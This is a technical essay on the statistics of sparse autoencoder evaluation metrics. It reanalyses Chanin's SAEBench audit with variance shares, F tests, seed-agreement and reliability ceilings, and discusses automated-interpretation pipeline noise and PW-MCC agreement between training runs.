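The variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference. The variants' averages differ by 6 points, so V_variant is 36/2 = 18. The two runs of each variant average 4 points apart, so V_seed is 16/2 = 8. Snapshots of the same run differ by 2 points, so V_snap is 4/2 = 2. Variants therefore account for 18/28, or 64%, of the total variance, training seeds for 29%, and snapshots for 7%.

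### How large a share chance can produce

The between-variant share is above zero even if the variants are equally good, because averages of noisy scores are never exactly equal. Suppose all 108 scores are independent noise with variance σ². Each variant's average is taken over 27 scores, so V_variant is about σ²/27. Each run's average is taken over nine, so V_seed is about σ²/9, and V_snap is about σ². The between-variant share is then typically about 3%.

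Some panels will have a larger share by chance, so Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of pure noise to find out how often this happens. The share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of them, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in fewer than 0.1%. He therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric separates the variants, and a share between 0.10 and 0.20 as weak evidence.

Only seven of 34 metrics exceed 0.20, counting each setting as a separate metric. They are sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, RAVEL's disentangle score, and four that Chanin calls core reconstruction metrics. Another 12 fall between 0.10 and 0.20, and 15 below 0.10.

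The seven metrics count as fewer than seven independent successes. One of the four reconstruction metrics, the fraction of latents that are alive (fire at least sometimes), doesn't measure reconstruction. The other three are squared error, explained variance and the cosine similarity between x and x̂. Explained variance is squared error on another scale, so both have a share of 0.39. The two metrics for the effect on the language model's predictions, cross-entropy loss and KL divergence, have shares below 0.20.

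### Allowing for the luck of a training run

A more serious problem is that the simulation treats every score as independent noise, but snapshots of the same run share noise. If a run happens to produce a good latent for French, all its later snapshots will probably have one too. Averaging over nine snapshots doesn't remove this shared noise, so the averages of equally good variants can differ much more than they do in the simulation.

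In the extreme case where all the noise comes from training seeds, equally good variants would exceed 0.20 more than half the time. With the mixture of seed and snapshot noise that Chanin measured for RAVEL's disentangle score, they would exceed it roughly 10% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% in his simulation.

A standard analysis of variance avoids this problem by comparing the variants with the runs. If the variants are equally good, an average over three runs should vary about a third as much as a single run. The ratio

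F = 3 × V_variant / V_seed

should therefore be about 1. With four variants and three seeds, it exceeds 4.07 by chance only 5% of the time. This test also removes another distortion. Chanin acknowledges that V_snap includes any steady improvement during training, which lowers the between-variant share of metrics that improve. V_snap doesn't appear in F.

This table gives F for some of the metrics, calculated from Chanin's rounded shares. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the rankings of the four variants on different training seeds, averaged over the three pairs of seeds.

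| Score | Variant share | Seed share | Snapshot share | F | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | over 200 | +1.00 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | about 15 | +0.87 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10.1 | +0.67 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 9.0 | +0.87 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 8.3 | +0.67 |
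| TPP, 2 latents deleted | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 6.4 | +0.73 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 4.4 | +0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 | +0.20 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 2.3 | −0.20 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 | −0.33 |

RAVEL's disentangle score exceeds Chanin's bar but not the threshold for F, and its rankings are barely consistent across seeds, so the evidence that it separates these variants is weak. KL divergence, by contrast, falls below the bar but has a high F, and its rankings are consistent across seeds. Automated interpretation passes narrowly, and rounding in the shares could change that result.

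TPP with 500 deleted latents separates the variants consistently, but its score falls so much during training that its between-variant share is low. The decline also means that the metric may be consistently wrong.

Some of Chanin's conclusions hold under this test. Reconstruction separates the variants most clearly, sae-probes separates them better than sparse probing does, and SCR and TPP don't separate them with 10 deleted latents. But three seeds are very few. The between-variant share of sae-probes is 0.27 at k = 1, 0.15 at k = 2 and 0.25 at k = 5. There is no obvious reason for k = 2 to be worse than both its neighbours, so differences of this size are probably due to chance. Chanin also warns against reading much into individual values.

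### Which variant comes out on top

For nine of the 34 metrics, each of the three training seeds produces a different best variant. The nine include sparse probing at k = 1 and both SCR and TPP with 10 deleted latents. Chanin points out that a researcher who trains each variant once could report any of three winners, depending on the seed.

If a metric ranked the variants at random, a different variant would often win for each seed. With four variants and three seeds, there are 4³ = 64 possible outcomes, and all three winners differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of them, or about 38%. Among 34 random metrics, we would expect about 13 to have three different winners, which is more than the nine that Chanin found, so he presents the nine as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

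It is more informative when the same SAE wins on a metric across all three seeds. If winners were random, this would happen only 4/64 of the time, or about 6%, so we would expect it for about two metrics. Chanin found nine. Several of these are near duplicates, such as squared error and explained variance, but the winners are still more stable overall than they would be by chance.

Counting winners also discards information. If two variants are nearly tied for first and far ahead of the others, a metric can separate good variants from bad ones and still have different winners on different seeds. At k = 1, sae-probes has two winners across the three seeds, even though its F is among the highest.

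### When a metric should not separate two SAEs

We don't know how much the four variants differ in true quality, which makes all these tests harder to interpret. If the variants recover features equally well, an ideal metric should give them the same score. Its between-variant share would then be near zero, and the variant that scored highest would depend on the seed.

Squared error ranks the variants in the same order on every seed, from n = 1 (best) to n = 4 (worst), so they differ in some way. But this difference may have little to do with features. Each extra set adds another reconstruction task for the inner latents, which probably raises the full SAE's own error. On synthetic data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction, so the variant with the lowest error may not have the best features. At k = 5, n = 2 scores best on sae-probes on all three seeds.

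Whole architectures can also be nearly tied in true quality, as BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are on synthetic data. If a metric clearly separated these two, the difference would need some explanation.

Synthetic data could show whether sparse probing, SCR and TPP are too insensitive to separate the four variants or whether the variants don't differ. A researcher would train the same variants on SynthSAEBench from several seeds, then calculate F for GT-MCC, GT-F1 and each proxy metric. A proxy is too insensitive if the variants differ on GT-MCC or GT-F1 but not on the proxy. If they don't differ on the ground-truth measures either, the proxy has no difference to detect. The ground-truth measures should need few seeds, because when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs at each setting, the spread between seeds was too small to see on their graphs for most settings. Training five seeds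 of each variant, or twenty SAEs, would take less than seven hours on one high-end GPU.

The answer might not hold for Gemma-2-2b, where the same variants could differ by more or less. It also wouldn't cover automated interpretation or RAVEL, which need a real language model. To test these metrics, a researcher could damage a working SAE in steps, for example by replacing 1%, 5% and 20% of its latents with random ones. The researcher would then know the correct order, and the smallest amount of damage that reliably lowers the score would show how sensitive the metric is. This test would probably overstate the metric's sensitivity, because random damage may be easier to detect than the differences between two well-trained SAEs.

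### The same method for language-model benchmarks

People who train language models have a similar problem. They compare training methods on small models and hope that the better method will also be better for a large one. The standard in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) is that an improvement should be larger than the variation between training seeds. The usual error bar isn't enough to judge this. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated its own training with new seeds, the scores varied about twice as much as that error bar suggested.

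*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an SNR much like Chanin's. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of the scores from one model's last few snapshots, also divided by the average. The values aren't comparable with Chanin's, because the paper doesn't remove a trend and the gap tends to grow with the number of models.

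They also checked whether a higher SNR leads to better decisions. They took models trained on 25 different collections of text and measured how often a benchmark ranked two collections in the same order with small models as with billion-parameter models. Across benchmarks, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with SNR. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well, which supports Chanin's choice to divide signal by noise.

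Researchers could run a similar check on SAEs by testing whether a metric's ranking of small or briefly trained SAEs holds for larger or longer-trained ones. But agreement would show only that the metric is consistent, since it could rank both small and large SAEs by the wrong property. This is less of a problem for benchmarks because their questions have correct answers, so a large model's high score is usually evidence of ability.

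Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with different seeds or data orders and found that benchmarks with more noise between runs also had more noise between snapshots. They therefore use snapshots in place of extra training runs to save compute. This shortcut doesn't seem to carry over to SAEs. In Chanin's Matryoshka panel, the ratio of seed variance to snapshot variance ranges from about 0.01 for TPP with 500 deleted latents to 4 for SCR with 20, so snapshots alone would greatly understate the noise in some SAE metrics.

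Sparse probing at k = 1 has a seed variance about three times its snapshot variance, so the standard deviation of its total noise is twice that of the snapshot noise alone. If the same ratio held for the four very different SAEs, which Chanin trained only once each, the SNR of 4.2 would fall to about 2.1. The correction for sae-probes at k = 1 would be small.

With several seeds, a researcher can also keep improvement during training out of the noise estimate without fitting a curve. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) does this for benchmark questions, using eight training runs of a small language model and ten snapshots from each. It measures the variance between runs at each snapshot, then averages over snapshots. The runs being compared have had the same amount of training, so the improvement they share cancels out.

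### Making metrics more discriminating

Chanin attributes the advantage of sae-probes to its many tasks and better-regularized probes. More tasks should help because an SAE that happens to have a poor latent for one concept may have a good one for another, and this luck averages out more over 113 tasks than over SAEBench's 35. Those 35 tasks also come from only five datasets, so if a training run happens to produce good latents for professions, the SAE may do well on many of the profession tasks at once.

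A fixed penalty can suit one SAE's latents better than another's. Cross-validation should help because it chooses the penalty separately for each probe, so the score depends less on an arbitrary setting. Chanin's results don't show how much each change contributes, because sae-probes differs from sparse probing in both its tasks and how it chooses the penalty. Running the sae-probes procedure on SAEBench's 35 tasks would separate the two effects.

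Heineman and colleagues show that adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't always improve it. They ranked the subjects in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, by SNR and kept only the top 16. Agreement between small and large models was 2.6 percentage points higher on these subjects than on the full test. Poor questions may be part of the reason. Half of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 with the lowest SNR.

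Selecting tasks this way is riskier for SAEs. The tasks that best separate a panel of SAEs might be the ones most sensitive to L0, in which case keeping them would make the metric more discriminating but less valid. A researcher should at least choose the tasks on one panel, test them on another, and check the selection against ground truth on synthetic data.

Another option is to use continuous scores, because accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong and so misses smaller changes in the model's confidence. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Heineman and colleagues raised the SNR from 2.0 to 41.8 by measuring the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Agreement between small and large models improved on 90% of their benchmarks. In SAEBench, SCR, TPP and the probing metrics all rely on accuracy and could use the probes' probabilities instead.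 This might also help with the saturation of sparse probing on synthetic data, but would need testing.

Averaging over the last few snapshots needs no extra training. For language models, it raised agreement on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. For SAEs, the benefit should depend on the source of the noise. TPP with 10 deleted latents should gain a lot, since snapshots account for 77% of its variance in the Matryoshka panel. Sparse probing at k = 1 should gain little, because most of its variance comes from training seeds.

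Only more training runs can reduce that part of the noise. A researcher needs about 17 runs of each variant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs. Chanin's runs of 300 million tokens take three hours each, so comparing two variants would take about 100 hours of training. With his longer runs of 12 hours, it would take about 400. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic benchmark partly because they consider training many seeds on language models often too expensive.

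### What the audit cost

Chanin ran all his experiments on single H100s, a high-end GPU from Nvidia. These are his approximate figures:

| Work | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Training the four very different SAEs | 48 |
| Training the 12 Matryoshka SAEs | 36 |
| Training the synthetic SAEs | under 20 |
| Scoring snapshots | 500–650 |
| Scoring fixed SAEs with new evaluation seeds | 40 |
| Scoring synthetic SAEs | 60 |

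The total is roughly 700 to 850 hours. Chanin estimates that the whole project, including experiments he left out of the paper, took two to three times that many.

Scoring snapshots accounts for about three quarters of the total because each of the 244 snapshots gets six evaluations. Someone testing one new metric would need much less. Chanin has released the SAEs, so there is nothing to train, and the F test needs only one score from each of the 12 Matryoshka runs. If the metric takes half an hour per SAE, scoring the final snapshots would take six hours. Scoring a few earlier snapshots from each run as well would reduce the jitter, and would take another six hours for each extra snapshot per run.

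## Agreeing with itself across settings

Most metrics in SAEBench have adjustable settings, such as how many latents a probe can use or how many texts it processes at a time. Chanin's fifth property, internal consistency, is that a metric should rank SAEs in the same order at all the values that users treat as interchangeable. The scores themselves can change. For example, if allowing more latents adds 0.05 to every SAE's score, the metric is still consistent because the ranking stays the same.

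Different metrics don't have to agree in this way, because they may measure different qualities. Even the two ground-truth measures, GT-MCC and GT-F1, can rank the same SAEs differently. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the activations to its role in the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. An SAE could therefore do well on sparse probing and badly on RAVEL without either score being wrong.

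### When two settings ask the same question

A setting is interchangeable if, without noise, changing it could not change which of two SAEs ranks higher. If it could, the setting affects what the metric measures, and a different ranking isn't necessarily a fault.

Different values of k, the number of latents a sparse probe uses, aren't interchangeable, because they can rank SAEs differently. Suppose half of the test texts are French. SAE A has one latent that detects French with 90% accuracy, and its other latents don't help. SAE B has ten latents, each of which fires on a different tenth of the French texts and on nothing else. At k = 1, the probe on A is 90% accurate, while the probe on B is only 55% accurate because it misses nine tenths of the French texts. At k = 10, A stays at 90%, but B reaches 100%. Both rankings are correct, because A has the best single latent for detecting French,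 but B's ten latents together detect it better than A's.

The batch size used to train probes shouldn't affect how SAEs rank. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty has a single lowest loss, so a probe trained until it reaches that loss should make the same predictions whatever the batch size. If the ranking changes with batch size, the probes probably haven't finished training.

Some choices look like technicalities but change the question. StefanHex warned in a forum comment that researchers use "explained variance" for different formulas, and contacted SAEBench's developers about offering both. One formula averages the squared error and the variance over all inputs and then divides. The other divides for each input and then averages. Here is an invented case with two inputs, whose squared distances from the average activation are 100 and 1:

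| | Squared errors | Average, then divide | Divide, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 20 and 0.1 | 1 − 20.1/101 = 0.80 | 1 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.85 |
| SAE B | 10 and 0.5 | 1 − 10.5/101 = 0.90 | 1 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70 |

The first formula gives most weight to inputs far from the average, while the second weights all inputs equally. The two formulas could therefore rank the same SAEs differently, even though papers report both as explained variance.

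### Sparse probing with one latent and with ten

On the four similar Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin found a correlation of −0.4 between sparse probing's rankings at k = 1 and k = 10. He calls this a metric family disagreeing with itself. Even if k were interchangeable, four SAEs are too few to support that conclusion. For four items, the Spearman correlation is

rho = 1 − D/10

where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. D is always an even number from 0 to 20, so only 11 values are possible. Suppose one setting gives the order A, B, C, D and the other gives B, D, C, A. The squared differences are 9, 1, 0 and 4, so D is 14 and rho is −0.4. If C and A then swap places at the bottom of the second ranking, rho becomes 0. Two random orders would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower in 9 of 24 cases, or about 38% of the time.

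The ranking at k = 1 is also unstable across training seeds. Its average correlation between seeds on these variants is −0.33, so retraining the SAEs changes the ranking about as much as changing k does.

The ranking of the two public Gemma SAEs does not reverse. The 16k SAE scores higher than the 65k SAE at k = 1, 2 and 5 (0.804 against 0.773 at k = 2). This is only one pair of SAEs, but each score is an average over five evaluation seeds.

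### Settings in Spurious Correlation Removal

SCR gives the same two SAEs different orders depending on N, the number of latents it deletes:

| Latents deleted | 65k SAE | 16k SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.287 |
| 20 | 0.263 | 0.363 |
| 50 | 0.349 | 0.410 |
| 100 | 0.364 | 0.347 |
| 500 | 0.351 | 0.302 |

The 16k SAE is far ahead up to 20 deletions, but the 65k SAE is ahead at 500, by slightly more than noise can easily explain. A wider SAE may split gender among more latents, so deleting ten of them removes less of the gender information. In that case, changing the number of deletions, N, changes what the metric measures, as changing k does in probing, and both rankings could be right.

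The synthetic results are harder to excuse, because SCR's correlation with GT-MCC goes from +0.65 at N = 10 to −0.64 at N = 500. These two numbers limit how far the two rankings can agree with each other. If two rankings have correlations a and b with the truth, the correlation between them must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With correlations of +0.65 and −0.64, the correlation between the two settings can range only from −1 to about +0.17, so they rank the synthetic SAEs in largely unrelated or opposite orders.

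Batch size is a better test of consistency, because it should be interchangeable. Chanin varied it for SCR with ten deleted latents, using one task seed and all 39 synthetic SAEs, including the controls:

| Batch size | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.72 | +0.65 |
| 16 (default) | +0.79 | +0.70 |
| 32 | +0.70 | +0.61 |
| 64 | +0.54 | +0.49 |

A purely technical setting shouldn't make this much difference. But the table shows how well each ranking correlates with the truth, not with the other rankings. By the same formula, the correlation between the rankings at batch sizes 16 and 64 could be anywhere from −0.09 to +0.94. Chanin could calculate it directly from the scores.

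The choice of tasks matters about as much as the batch size. At the default batch size, the correlation with GT-MCC is +0.79 for this task seed but averages +0.64 over all three seeds, so the other two average about +0.57. All four batch sizes used the same nine tasks, so the drop at 64 is probably real for those tasks. Other tasks might favour a different batch size. Training the probes until their loss stops falling would remove the need to choose a batch size.

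### Agreement between different metrics

Chanin also compared the rankings from different metrics, counting each setting as a separate score and keeping only scores with an SNR of at least 1. The average correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. He concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different.

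The +0.44 may overstate how much the metrics agree about features. It includes pairs of settings of the same metric, such as sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 2. The four SAEs also differ in L0, so any scores that rise with L0 will tend to agree.

Low agreement is also ambiguous, because noise lowers the correlation between two metrics even if they measure the same thing. Classical test theory gives the size of this effect in terms of each metric's reliability R, the stable share of its variance. If the two metrics' noise is independent, it leaves their covariance unchanged. But it makes each metric's variance 1/R times as large as the variance of its stable part. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

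observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R_A × R_B)

Two metrics that each have a reliability of 0.3 should therefore have an observed correlation of at most about 0.3, even if they measure exactly the same quality. The formula is only approximate for rankings.

To use it, we have to decide what counts as noise. Chanin's variance shares for the similar SAEs give two possible ceilings. The last column averages the ceiling over all pairs of his 34 scores.

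| What counts as noise | R, sae-probes (k = 1) | R, RAVEL disentangle | Ceiling for this pair | Average ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds and snapshots | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Snapshots only | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

An observed +0.08 would be fairly good agreement if the ceiling were 0.13, with noise explaining much of the shortfall, but poor if the ceiling were 0.38. The higher ceiling suits Chanin's comparison better because every metric scored the same four trained SAEs. An SAE that turned out well by chance in training is still better, so two metrics that measure the same quality should both give it a high score.

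The right ceiling is probably higher still, because the scores that passed Chanin's SNR filter should be more reliable than the average of all 34, and because the snapshot variance includes improvement during training, which isn't noise. So most of the disagreement about these four SAEs seems real, although the +0.08 could change a lot with four other SAEs.

Noise explains even less of the disagreement about the very different SAEs. An SNR of s corresponds to a reliability of s²/(1 + s²), which is 0.76 for automated interpretation and 0.87 for RAVEL's disentangle score. The ceiling on the correlation between these two scores is 0.82, and it is at least 0.5 for every pair that passed the filter.

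To test whether two metrics agree about variants rather than about particular SAEs, a researcher could rank the variants with one metric on the SAEs from the first training seed and with the other metric on the SAEs from the second. Chance differences between training runs would then affect the two rankings independently, and the lower ceiling would apply.

### Changing the automated interpretation pipeline

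Automated interpretation involves many choices, including which texts to use and which language model writes the descriptions. The fullest test of these choices comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored about 250 latents at a time from SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, in four ways:

- For simulation, a language model predicts from the description how strongly the latent fires, and the score is the correlation with its actual values.
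- For detection, the judge decides which texts activate the latent, much as in SAEBench.
- For fuzzing, the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description, as in the Neuronpedia tests that Chen examined.
- For purity, the judge picks out the texts that express the concept, and the score is high if the latent fires more strongly on those texts than on others.

These four scores aren't interchangeable. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still score well on simulation, which favours descriptions that cover every case where the latent fires.

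Van der Ben and colleagues then changed one part of the pipeline at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate a latent most strongly, two language models to write descriptions, and three paraphrases of each description. For comparison, they also scored standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. These are the percentages of the variance from each source, for Pythia and then Apertus:

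| Score | Text collection | Random draw | Describing model | Paraphrase | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38, 39 | 50, 47 | 5, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Detection | 60, 46 | 20, 17 | 11, 9 | 8, 13 | 1, 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48, 29 | 11, 8 | 11, 6 | 29, 57 | 0, 0 |
| Purity | 24, 23 | 63, 62 | 7, 9 | 7, 5 | 0, 1 |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages for a few of these, but either way the pipeline changes together matter more than architecture for every score and both models. The researchers therefore warn against comparing architectures across papers that used different pipelines.

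The pipeline and architecture percentages aren't directly comparable. The pipeline percentages reflect how much a single latent's score changes. The architecture percentage can reflect only differences between groups of latents, because latents in different SAEs don't correspond to one another. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents, which removes most of the noise that is independent across latents. If each latent's score has independent noise of 0.1, the average has noise of about 0.003. The study also kept the pipeline fixed when it compared architectures, so it doesn't show whether a different pipeline would rank them differently.

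Simulation scores seem to contain noise that affects all latents at once, which averaging over latents doesn't remove. On Pythia, the average score over 239 latents ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five random draws. If the noise were independent across latents, these averages should have varied by only about 0.02. One latent got nearly identical descriptions in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to the texts used for scoring. Detection scores were much steadier, with averages from 0.611 to 0.629 across draws and from 0.655 to 0.688 across text collections.

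The results are most worrying for anyone who wants to pick out individual latents. When only the random draw changed, the ten best latents by simulation, detection or purity overlapped about as much as two random sets of ten, which would share fewer than one latent on average. Paraphrasing had little effect by comparison. On Apertus, about nine of the ten best latents by simulation or detection stayed the same, although this may overstate their stability because the same language model wrote the paraphrases and judged them.

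Random draws and paraphrases are arbitrary, so they shouldn't affect which latents look interpretable. Changing the text collection can change what the metric measures, since a latent for computer code may be easy to describe on GitHub and hard to describe on Wikipedia. But the latents that scored best by simulation also differed between the Pile and C4. Both are collections of general web text, so specialization is a less likely explanation for that difference.

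Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before comparing SAEs. They suggest requiring a reliability of at least 0.5 for individual latents and an overlap among the best latents of at least twice what is expected by chance. Detection's reliability across draws was only 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus.

Another approach is to score latents without descriptions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* argues that scores based on descriptions mix up how interpretable a latent is with how well the pipeline describes and tests it. Without a description, scores would no longer depend on which model writes it or how it is worded. They would still depend on the choice of texts, which accounts for most of the variance in simulation, detection and purity.

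### Circuits and the choice of ablation

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to explain how the network does some task. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate (disable) the rest of the network and check how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method.

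The task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation, which is how the researcher replaces the activations outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit is meant to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the researcher uses activations from a similar sentence about different people, the replacements still carry the information that a name should come next, and the circuit only has to choose the right name. If the researcher uses zeros, the circuit has to supply that information too. The same circuit could therefore score high on the first test and low on the second.

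SCR involves the same choice, since it sets deleted latents to zero but could set them to their average. In the earlier simplified example, setting a perfect SAE's spurious latent to zero gave a score of 1 when the biased probe's threshold was 0.9 and −1 when it was 1.1. Using the latent's average instead would add 0.5 to the probe's total on every input. Inputs with the target feature would then total 1.5 and the others 0.5, so the probe would always be right with either threshold, and the perfect SAE would score 1. Chanin could test this on the synthetic panel by rescoring the oracle.

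## Agreement between training runs as a metric, tested against the five properties

All the metrics in Chanin's audit score one SAE at a time. Another approach is to train the same SAE twice with different seeds and measure how well the two runs agree. If SAEs find a model's true features, both runs should end up with the same directions despite their different random starting weights. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report this agreement alongside reconstruction and sparsity, and they propose a metric for it called PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient). PW-MCC isn't part of SAEBench, but the same five properties apply to it.

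### How researchers measure agreement

PW-MCC pairs decoder directions one to one and averages their similarity, as GT-MCC does, but it compares an SAE with a second trained SAE instead of with the true features. The two SAEs are trained with the same data and settings but different seeds. With three or more runs, the researcher scores every pair of runs and averages the results.

The score is 1 if both runs have the same directions in any order. It describes a training recipe, not a single SAE.

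An average cosine similarity of 0.80 could mean that every matched pair of latents is 37 degrees apart, or that 80% of the pairs are identical and the rest are perpendicular. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore counts shared latents instead. A latent is shared if its encoder and decoder directions match those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Most pairs were either very similar or nearly unrelated. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

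Song and colleagues' results are more favourable. Their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2b. On Pythia, 83% of latent pairs had a similarity of at least 0.58. A language model rated the similarity of these pairs' descriptions 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Agreement was higher for more common latents, averaging 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

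An earlier version of *Position* (2025) attributed the 30% figure to standard SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs, the type that Song and colleagues found most consistent. Width may explain part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents across training runs.

### Why correct features should be reproducible

The theoretical case for PW-MCC comes from work on when a vector can be written as a sparse sum in only one way. For example, an SAE with directions along both axes and the diagonal can write the vector (1, 1) in two ways. A set of directions satisfies the spark condition at sparsity k if no vector has two different representations with at most k active latents. Equivalently, no direction in any set of 2k is a weighted sum of the others in that set.

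Song and colleagues adapt a theorem to show that two SAEs must have the same decoder directions, apart from order and length, if both satisfy the spark condition and exactly reconstruct a suitable set of vectors using k active latents per vector. If the true features also meet these conditions, the theorem applies with them in place of one SAE, so the other SAE must have found them.

The theorem guarantees this for a particular set of k × C(n, k)² vectors, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16 latents and k = 3, this is 3 × 560² = 940,800 vectors. With 16,384 latents and k = 20, it is about 10¹³³, far more than the 500 million tokens Song and colleagues trained on. Fewer vectors may be enough in practice, but SAEs on language models also don't reconstruct activations exactly. *Position* claimed that TopK training directly optimizes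 for the theorem's conditions. The 2026 version instead treats high agreement on language models as empirical evidence, not a guarantee.

### Tracking ground truth

In their main synthetic test, Song and colleagues used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. The SAEs had 16 latents to match the number of features. TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of about 0.97, and standard SAEs reached 0.63. PW-MCC ended close to GT-MCC for both.

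The two scores diverged when the number of latents didn't match the number of features:

| Latents | True features | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, several can match the same feature, in ways that differ between runs. PW-MCC also includes the 80 surplus latents, which GT-MCC leaves out. In another test with 80 latents and 800 features, the researchers split the features into 100 groups, with only one group active at a time. PW-MCC rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but GT-MCC stayed at about 0.74. PW-MCC can therefore rise slightly without better recovery of the true features.

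### The score that random directions would get

Random directions also resemble one another to some extent, especially when there are few dimensions. These are rough calculations of the PW-MCC that two sets of random directions would get, next to the scores that Song and colleagues report:

| SAE | Dimensions | Latents | Chance | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 800 features in one group | 20 | 80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
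| TopK on Pythia-160M | 768 | 16,384 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| TopK on Gemma-2-2b | 2,304 | 65,536 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

The scores on language models are far above chance, but some of the synthetic scores aren't. In the main test, with 16 directions in eight dimensions, chance is about 0.6, so the standard SAE's 0.63 is barely better than random. That test therefore compared one nearly perfect SAE with one that had recovered almost nothing. We can't tell from it whether PW-MCC can rank the SAEs in between, which are the ones researchers usually want to compare.

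Two studies from 2026 use random directions as a baseline. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with limited computing time, reconstruction can appear converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of chance. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found a similar delay in a small network trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000, ending at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. Researchers therefore can't use reconstruction to judge whether two runs have had time to agree.

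### Runs that agree on the wrong directions

Suppose a latent's decoder direction has a similarity of g to its true feature, and the rest of the direction is error. We can write it as

d = g w + √(1 − g²) e

where w is the feature's direction and e is an error direction perpendicular to it. If another run has the same g but an error direction e′, the similarity between the two runs is

g² + (1 − g²)(e · e′)

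When the errors are unrelated, e · e′ is about 0 and the agreement between runs is about g², or 0.64 when g = 0.8. When the errors are the same, e · e′ is 1 and the runs agree perfectly, whatever g is. Song and colleagues describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC, but it can be relied on as one only if the errors are mostly unrelated.

Feature absorption could easily produce shared errors, because the training loss encourages it and is the same in every run. If the "short" latent absorbs the "starts with S" direction to the same degree in both runs, the two latents will match perfectly even though both are wrong. Song and colleagues' synthetic features have no hierarchy, so their tests couldn't reveal this problem.

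A shared starting point is an even simpler source of false agreement. If two of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen decoders started from the same random directions, their PW-MCC would be exactly 1, though neither had learned anything. Two soft-frozen decoders with the same start would have a PW-MCC of about 0.8² = 0.64, even if they moved in unrelated directions as far as their limit of 0.8 allowed.

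This can happen in practice. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They suspect the shared seed is why an earlier study matched latents so successfully between SAEs on neighbouring layers. Using a different seed for each run removes this problem, but not errors that the loss encourages.

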